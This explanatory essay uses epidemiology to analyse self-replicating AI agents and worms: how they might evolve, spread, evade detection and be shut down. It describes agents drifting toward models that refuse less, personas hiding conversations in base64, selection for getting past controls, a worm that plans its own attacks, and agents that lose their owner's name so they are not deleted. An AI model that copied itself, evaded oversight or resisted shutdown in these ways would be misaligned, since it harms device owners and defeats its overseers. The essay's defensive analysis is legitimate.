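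Müller and colleagues give Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, as an example of an ecosystem. Ray put a self-copying program of 80 instructions into a computer's memory, where its descendants competed for space and processing time. Random errors altered some of the copies. Parasites of only 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost the code for copying themselves and used a neighbor's. Nobody had designed them, and they depended on their neighbors much as a biological virus depends on a cell. Ray had written a special machine language to make this possible, because random changes usually break ordinary code.

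The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, is harder to classify. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the new version on programming problems. Good versions join the archive and can become parents. Its developers reported that the score on one set of problems rose from 20% to 50%, so inherited edits can help an agent when a good test removes the bad ones. Müller and colleagues think the system is moving toward an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees because people chose the tests, and he seems right. An agent on its own would be tested much more crudely, by whether it could still pay its bills.

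Müller and colleagues object that nobody has central control over open-weight models and agent templates. Anyone can copy or modify them, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops without a central plan, and dogs have developed in different directions because people want different things from them. Some people will breed agents for attacks or scams, but he attributes that harm to the people who wanted it.

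In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more an intelligent agency directs it. When people direct it, as they usually do now by deciding to download a template and run it, they also have more control. But an agent that revises its own files and decides when to copy itself is directing its own evolution, which could then be both less Darwinian and less under human control.

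An agent like BobClaw could be half domesticated. Its files might evolve unsupervised while a company kept training the model that reads them, including to refuse certain requests. Selection among the files couldn't directly change what the model refuses, but it could favor files that led agents to switch to a model that refuses less.

Müller and colleagues ask whether we are approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment", meaning an event like the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Boudry thinks this is overblown because the coronavirus's ancestors had been selected for spreading over an enormously long time, and AI systems have no such history. Boudry is right about this history, but it may matter less for agents. Developers already select models for solving problems and persisting at tasks, and those abilities would also help an agent spread.

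He concludes that current techniques are not bringing AI close to blind evolution. But he thinks it plausible that some systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because somebody releases them, and in *What Does AI Want?* he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects a long arms race like the one with computer viruses, which neither side has won, rather than the end of the world.

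### Harm and spread

Boudry also writes that viruses often become less lethal over time. The classic example is myxoma, a virus that Australian scientists released in 1950 to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, the most common strains killed between 70% and 95%. Mosquitoes carried the virus, so strains that let rabbits live longer had more time to spread.

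Viruses don't always become milder over time. For centuries, smallpox kept killing about three in ten of the people it infected. A virus tends to become milder only if harming its host reduces its spread.

Agents in stolen cloud accounts might face a similar trade-off. Suppose a quiet strain makes one successful copy every ten days and lasts an average of 30 days before the account's owner notices it, so its R is 3. A faster strain makes three copies every ten days but spends more of the owner's money and lasts only 5 days, so its R is 1.5.

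The greedy strain eventually dies out, because once the quiet strain occupies two thirds of the suitable accounts, only a third of a greedy agent's attempts can succeed and its R falls to 0.5. But while accounts are plentiful, the greedy strain grows faster because it makes copies sooner. After 60 days, one greedy agent would have become about 400 on average, and one quiet agent about 55. If real agents behaved like this, mild strains would be unlikely to dominate early in an outbreak.

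Douglas applies the same trade-off to the Spiral Personas that Lopez described. He expects the harm to depend on how the pattern spreads.

| Route | Biological counterpart | Harm to the user |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship between a user and a persona | Close contact | Low, because the user has to keep coming back |
| A user who posts seeds online | An insect that carries a disease | Higher, because the user only has to be well enough to post |
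| Posts that end up in the training data of later models | Contaminated soil or water | Potentially highest, because the user no longer matters after posting |
| Messages between AI systems | Close contact between AI systems | Uncertain, because spread no longer depends on people at all |

Douglas acknowledges that the second route may not behave as the theory predicts. A visibly ill user may discourage others, but a public breakdown also attracts attention, which could help the pattern spread.

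### Douglas's predictions

Three parasitologists who read Douglas's essay found it broadly sensible from the point of view of their field. The essay's most testable prediction is that distinct strains will develop for different transmission routes, such as one suited to long relationships and another to Reddit. If the personas still have the same style, behavior and target users in late 2026, Douglas would take that as evidence against strong selection. He would also count it against the theory if individual personas commonly used several routes at once.

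Some results in *Mind Viruses* support the idea behind this prediction, since texts that spread by one route sometimes failed to spread by another. But the researchers did the selecting, as breeders do, so the results can't show that Spiral Personas have split into strains on their own. Testing that would require comparing posts from late 2026 with those Lopez collected in 2025. Douglas adds that if few people are affected, too few generations may have passed for strains to appear.

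He also expects personas to converge on traits that survive copying, such as wanting to continue, arguing for AI rights and spreading seeds, while spirals and alchemical symbols come and go. The laboratory evidence on this is mixed. Successful texts usually asked for word-for-word copying, but their themes of resonance and consciousness seem to have come mainly from the model that wrote them. Similarly, many personas may express a wish to continue simply because the models they run on tend to express one.

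Douglas's third prediction is that if AI companies suppress these personas, subtler ones will appear within months. Lopez had already found conversations in base64, an encoding that most people can't read at sight. Müller and colleagues argue more generally that any control on evolving AI that is less than 100% effective will select for the ability to get around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

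Selection needs some variants that do a little better than the rest, and the warning about mind viruses left few of these because it stopped nearly every text at the first agent. In 15 generations, selection produced no text that got past the warning for more than one hop. A weaker warning that let a few texts through might have led to a resistant one, much as too low a dose of an antibiotic can leave the hardiest bacteria alive.

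Finally, Douglas expects more personas that are quiet and do their users little damage, some that are very harmful, and fewer in between. He is particularly unsure about this prediction, which would be hard to check because people rarely report a persona that causes no trouble.

### Agents can plan

A virus has no aims and can't try something else when a drug blocks it. The population adapts only if some particles already resist the drug or a later mutation helps. An AI agent can get past a new obstacle within hours, as the worm built by Guan and colleagues did when it worked out an attack for each machine. What one agent learns can also reach agents that aren't its descendants. OpenAI's agents, for example, picked up techniques from one another through a message board.

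Boudry would be wary of saying that such agents want anything. He distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures, which persist in every situation and include self-preservation, from the narrow goals that people give to programs. He says a language model does nothing without a request. That describes a chatbot better than an OpenClaw agent, which can wake every half hour without anyone writing to it. But an agent can wake on schedule without wanting to survive, and the OpenClaw user who found the agent passive would probably agree with Boudry.

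Planning also gives agents ways to fail that viruses don't have. Some agents deleted an infectious text from their own files, some gave up such a text after another agent argued with them, and some paid twice for the same data.

A model's abilities and instructions predict how a single agent will respond to a new obstacle much better than evolutionary theory does. A test like RepliBench addresses that case directly. Most agents today have also gone through too few generations, with too much human supervision, for natural selection to explain much of what they do.

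Selection becomes the better explanation for agents' traits when many agents have copied themselves over many generations and nobody is choosing which ones continue. It is especially useful for explaining traits that no agent intended. Suppose owners delete any runaway copy they recognize as theirs. Copies whose notes happen to leave out the owner's name will last longer and leave more descendants, until most of the population has no owner's name in its files, even though no agent tried to hide.

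## Does the comparison show how to stop agents that spread?

Deleting a runaway copy, isolating an infected machine, repairing a flaw and closing an account all lower the reproduction number (R). Defenders don't have to catch every copy if they can keep R below 1. The comparison with disease is a good guide to whether a measure would reduce contacts, the chance of infection or the length of an infection. It is less help in deciding who should act, because public health has no equivalent of a model provider.

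### Detection and isolation

Health authorities stopped SARS in 2003 without a vaccine. Patients were most infectious several days after they fell ill, so hospitals could usually isolate them in time. Isolation works less well against influenza, which people can pass on before they feel sick.

How easily a spreading agent can be stopped depends largely on whether a copy does anything noticeable before it makes another. BobClaw might not do so, which is why *Personality Self-Replicators* treats noticing such an agent as the first obstacle to shutting it down.

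An agent that carries its own weights is easier to spot. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic's researchers expect a trade-off between stealth and speed. Such a worm would have to send several gigabytes to each new device, often between machines that don't normally communicate. A TV box sending that much data would be better evidence of a worm than one receiving it, which may just be playing a film.

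The worm that Guan and colleagues built also left consistent traces, such as trying the same stolen passwords on machine after machine, though an attacker's version might hide such traces. The worm's slowness helps defenders more, but Guan and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as models become cheaper and faster to run.

A company can disconnect its own infected machines, but few people would know if their oven was infected. According to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Anthropic suggests that internet providers notify customers with infected devices and restrict them to a short list of safe websites. This worked very well when providers used it against Mirai, a botnet of routers and cameras that helped knock Amazon, Reddit and Twitter offline for many users in 2016. The method should work against an AI worm too, because the provider doesn't need to know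 how the worm chooses its targets. But it would not stop an infected device from reaching others in the same home.

### Treatment and immunity

Mirai also showed why treatment alone may not be enough. Treatment shortens an infection, but it doesn't make the machine immune unless somebody also fixes the weakness that let the malware in. Restarting an infected camera removed Mirai from its memory, but if the owner kept the factory password, the camera could be infected again within minutes. Guan and colleagues say that surviving copies of their worm could likewise reinfect cleaned machines.

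Defenders have an advantage over doctors because they can redesign the host. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, but nobody can update the cells of everyone on Earth. A model provider can also retrain the model that reads the files of all BobClaw's descendants. Owners can add a warning to an agent's identity file, which worked well against mind viruses in the laboratory.

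Fixing one flaw does less to stop a worm that devises its own attacks, so defenders need measures that make many attacks harder at once. Such measures are more like clean drinking water, which prevents many diseases, than like a vaccine, which usually prevents one. Guan and colleagues recommend having AI search for flaws before an attacker does, testing and installing fixes automatically, and dividing networks so that each machine can reach only a few others. On their test network, R would be about 3.5 if defenders took ten days to remove each copy. Two further measures that each halved R would bring it down to just under 0.9.

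Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, told Engadget that the right response looks like the repairs, isolation and good passwords that security staff have long relied on. He thinks even misbehaving agents will "have a hard time" against well-defended devices. This seems right for devices that somebody maintains.

The worst-defended devices are often ones that nobody looks after, such as cheap TV boxes. They can sustain an outbreak even if most of the world's machines are immune, just as measles can spread in an unvaccinated community in a country with high vaccination rates. Governments can require better security in new devices, but this doesn't fix the ones people already own. The UK has banned easily guessable default passwords, and TechRadar lists automatic updates and longer support as other possible requirements.

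It is also hard to make an open-weight model itself refuse to act as a worm. Chris Canal, who runs the model-testing company EquiStamp, told Engadget that there are many ideas for doing this but "nothing robust so far".

### Four places to intervene

*Personality Self-Replicators* lists four main ways to shut down a spreading agent: through its hosting, its model, its money, or flaws in its software. The essay is mostly about agents that use a provider's model, and the effectiveness of these measures is very different against agents that carry their own model.

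| | Who can act | Agent that uses a provider's model | Agent that carries its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Cloud companies | Strong, once they find the server | Strong on rented machines, weak on hijacked devices |
| Model access | Model providers | Strongest while few companies sell good enough models | No effect |
| Payments | Banks, card companies, cryptocurrency exchanges | Moderate | Weak if the agent steals its computing power |
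| Flaws in the agent's software | Developers, security researchers, police | Uncertain | Uncertain, but more important because other measures are weaker |

**Hosting.** A cloud company can turn off any server it owns. eggsyntax advises these companies to plan how to detect servers that make frequent requests to model providers, and then watch them for dangerous behavior. Many ordinary businesses run servers like this, so frequent requests are only a reason to look more closely. If an agent runs on hijacked home devices, there is no cloud company to ask, and the internet provider is probably the next best choice.

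**Model access.** A provider can refuse an agent's requests, which is a bit like a cell blocking a virus from using its ribosomes. Identifying which agents to refuse is harder. Suppose a provider has a million accounts that run agents, and 100 of those agents are runaways. A detector that catches 99% of the runaways and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about 10,100 accounts, only 99 of them correctly. Asking each flagged customer to confirm that the agent is theirs would be much better than cutting them all off. eggsyntax also expects it to be difficult to tell harmful agents from acceptable ones that work somewhat independently for a responsible person.

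None of this affects an agent with its own weights. Guan and colleagues call controls at model companies "structurally irrelevant" to their worm. That is true of the worm they designed, but a version that also used stolen accounts with providers would produce activity those companies could detect.

**Payments.** Card companies can easily block a card. eggsyntax is unsure how hard it would be to shut down a cryptocurrency token, but suggests that financial companies plan when to require stricter identity checks. Such checks could help, since every model in the original RepliBench tests failed a simulated one. Blocking payments would do little to stop an agent that steals its computing power, because it needs less money.

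A security flaw shared by a whole population of agents could let defenders disable all of them, and people found many flaws in OpenClaw. But developers repair popular frameworks quickly, so eggsyntax finds it hard to predict whether such flaws would last. Guan and colleagues' worm sometimes rewrote its own code, so its copies might not all keep the same flaw. An agent may also be running on an innocent person's computer, and defenders would usually need a court's permission to enter that computer and delete the agent.

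### Could anyone switch it off?

Some people argue that computer viruses show nobody could switch off a spreading AI. The Morris worm, ILOVEYOU, Conficker and WannaCry all continued after people unplugged infected machines, because copies were running elsewhere. AI models are also files, and people copy popular open-weight models to many sites as soon as they are released, so turning off one server would not remove them.

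A common reply is that AI models are too big to spread this way. A typical computer virus takes up a few megabytes at most, whereas the full version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025, is about 400 gigabytes. It would take hours to download on a home connection and wouldn't fit on many laptops, and future models may be larger.

This reply holds for a runaway copy of one of the largest models, but not for BobClaw, whose files are smaller than most photographs. It also assumes that capable models will keep getting larger, but smaller ones have been catching up. Qwen3.6-27B, which takes up much less space than DeepSeek-R1, copied itself across three countries in 2026.

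An agent's need for computing power is a better objection than its size, because a capable model has to run on hardware whose owner may notice the use. It may be impossible to delete every copy of an open-weight model, but stopping a particular agent only requires stopping the machines that run it. People who say AI can't be unplugged often treat these as the same task.

The history of malware is also less discouraging than the argument suggests. In May 2017, a security researcher largely halted the first version of WannaCry by registering a web address that the worm checked before it ran. Conficker fits the argument better, since it survived on neglected machines for years, but it did little harm there because a group of companies and researchers had blocked most of the web addresses its creators could have used to control it.

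The lack of a central switch is a more serious problem. Zhou and Freeman warn that a replicator on household devices would have "no centralized point to shut off". Some botnets have also lacked one. Machines infected with Gameover ZeuS, for example, which stole banking details, passed instructions directly to one another. In June 2014, authorities from 13 countries still cut the criminals off from the infected machines, although the US Department of Justice called the success temporary.

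Cutting off the criminals behind Gameover ZeuS worked because the infected machines needed their orders. An agent that carries its own model can decide what to do next without orders, so it would be harder to stop in this respect than Gameover ZeuS. An agent that rents its model is probably easier to stop, because it depends on legitimate companies that have good reason to cooperate.

An AI worm may also have weak points even without a central switch. Bailey expects that a real AI botnet would put only a small coordinating program on most devices and send it instructions from elsewhere in the network. In Guan and colleagues' design, most copies depended on the few machines with GPUs. The worm could redirect requests from one GPU machine to another, so defenders would have to find and clean all of them to leave the other copies unable to plan further actions. Defenders could start with those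 few machines, much as health workers can protect everyone else by first vaccinating the people with the most contacts.

### Emotet, smallpox and influenza

The Emotet botnet is a useful test of what a takedown can achieve. It began in 2014 by stealing banking details, and later its operators used it to install other criminals' malware. In 2021, as *Personality Self-Replicators* recounts, police from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests. Investigators then used Emotet's update system to send infected computers a program that removed it. That November, Emotet was spreading again, after its operators restarted it using machines that another botnet, TrickBot, had already infected.

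The police had cleaned nearly all the infected computers, but people who could restart the outbreak were still free. Smallpox had no such people behind it. It also had no animal host, most cases had an obvious rash, and one vaccination protected people for years. Health workers could therefore stop the virus from spreading by finding each case and vaccinating the people around it.

| | Smallpox | Influenza | Emotet | Spreading AI agents |
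|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhere else to survive | No | Birds, pigs and other animals | Other botnets, its operators' files | Neglected devices, other providers, stored files |
| Easy to recognize | Yes | Often not | Partly | Probably not, if they behave like ordinary agents |
| Lasting immunity | Yes | No, the vaccine needs frequent updates | Only against particular attacks | Only partial against agents that find new attacks |
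| People who would restart it | None known | None needed | Yes | Possibly |

On these points, agents look more like influenza or Emotet than smallpox. The owner of an agent that spread by accident would probably be glad to see it gone, which would help defenders. The agent's files might survive in a backup, but they would do nothing unless somebody ran them. However, eggsyntax notes that people might help agents spread for money or out of misguided ideology, and the creator of Automaton already wants such agents to exist.

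The operation against Emotet still prevented the botnet's operators from using it to attack anyone for about ten months. Influenza programs similarly prevent many deaths each year with no prospect of eliminating the virus, and people don't generally consider them a failure for that reason.

Anthropic's researchers seem to expect something similar for agents. CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* quotes them as saying that people should harden their systems but also prepare for a world where replicators "are here to stay". Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that they expect a future "awash with agents", including some outside human control. These forecasts don't show that an early outbreak would be impossible to eradicate.

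Early on, a population of agents could die out by chance. At an average of 1.2 successful copies per agent, a population of one dies out by itself about five times in six, but a population of a hundred almost never does. If defenders cut the hundred to ten, the chance that the rest would die out without further action rises to about 16%. eggsyntax urges companies to plan in advance, because a population that is easy to stop at first may become very difficult to stop once it has spread and begun to evolve.

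### Would partial suppression create harder agents?

One commenter in the online discussion of these agents drew the opposite lesson from antibiotics, arguing that reducing the number of agents without eliminating them all is about the worst thing defenders could do. The survivors would be the agents best able to resist, and they would no longer have to compete with the others for accounts and easy scam money.

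The arithmetic behind this is sound. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents can survive a new measure that removes 90% of the others each time defenders use it, and that the agents don't copy themselves between uses.

| Rounds | Ordinary agents | Resistant agents | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| 1 | 99 | 10 | 9% |
| 2 | About 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 3 | About 1 | 10 | 91% |

Almost every remaining agent is resistant by the end, but only 11 agents are left out of 1,000. Those 11 will die out as well if their R is below 1, but if it is above 1, they can grow into a population that the old measure barely affects, which would leave the defenders worse off.

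The warning therefore applies only if resistance passes from agents to their copies and enough resistant agents escape to keep the population going. The measure must also remove agents because they lack resistance. If a cloud company deleted half of all runaway agents at random, the survivors would be no more resistant than before.

Resistance to a defence may also slow an agent's spread. Stealth tends to reduce speed, so a measure that removes noisy agents might leave quieter ones that spread more slowly. These would be harder to find, but a slow outbreak gives defenders more time.

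There is no direct evidence of this kind of selection among agents, because nobody has had to suppress a large population of agents that copy themselves. In the closest test, selection against the warning about mind viruses produced no resistant text. Computer viruses did become better at avoiding antivirus software, but mainly because programmers changed them. A programmer can make such changes as easily after a complete takedown as after a partial one, and so can an agent that rewrites its own files. Leaving the weak agents alone would not stop either from doing so.

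Imperfect treatments can work when combined. Doctors treat HIV and tuberculosis with several drugs at once, because a microbe that resists one drug is unlikely to resist them all. Hosting companies, model providers and payment companies could similarly act together against an agent. If an agent had a one in ten chance of surviving each of three measures, and those chances were independent, it would have a one in a thousand chance of surviving all three.

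The commenter also thought it might be good for incompetent replicators to come first, because they would use up the money and accounts that a more capable one would need. This is plausible, but those resources belong to people, who would lose them either way. Repairing the accounts and stopping the scams would keep the same resources from a later agent without letting an earlier one take them first.

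### Should research on self-copying AI follow biosafety rules?

Laboratories that study dangerous viruses limit who can enter, filter the air and plan for accidents. Guan and colleagues took a similar approach with their worm, running it inside isolated virtual machines with four separate layers of protection that it could not control. Influenza doesn't look for another way out when it is contained, but the worm had rewritten its own code after some failed attempts, so they couldn't rely on any safeguard that it was able to change.

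Security tests can go wrong even without a worm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the real systems of three organizations during testing. Guan and colleagues recommend that independent experts review the containment for this kind of research separately from its scientific merits. That seems a good rule to borrow from biology, since researchers who badly want a result are not the best judges of whether the experiment is safe.

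Biologists have had more mixed experience with withholding research methods. In 2011, two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked the teams to leave key details out of their papers, but changed its mind in 2012 after they revised them, and journals published both papers. One difficulty was that nobody had a practical way to give the details only to scientists who needed them.

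Guan and colleagues are trying to set up such a system with the University of Toronto. Their paper leaves out parts of the worm's reasoning process, its tools and other details that would make it easier to rebuild. They consulted several Canadian government bodies before releasing the paper. They plan to publish the test network, so others can try out defenses, and to let vetted researchers request access to the worm.

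The Toronto researchers had good reason to withhold their scaffold, because they found that it made a small public model far more capable than earlier tests had suggested. But withholding it will probably only delay others, since a skilled team could develop a good scaffold without seeing theirs.

Zhou and Freeman's spreading test involved less that could help an attacker, because getting into its unprotected devices was, as Engadget puts it, "trivial". In AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, cautions that nobody has independently verified the results. If researchers withhold methods from the public, it becomes more important to give outside experts access, because otherwise nobody can check a company's alarming claims about its competitors' models.

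Restricting a virus to a few laboratories is a biosafety measure with no good equivalent for AI. After Janet Parker's death, laboratories around the world destroyed their smallpox samples or handed them over, until only two official stocks remained. Nobody can collect every copy of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.
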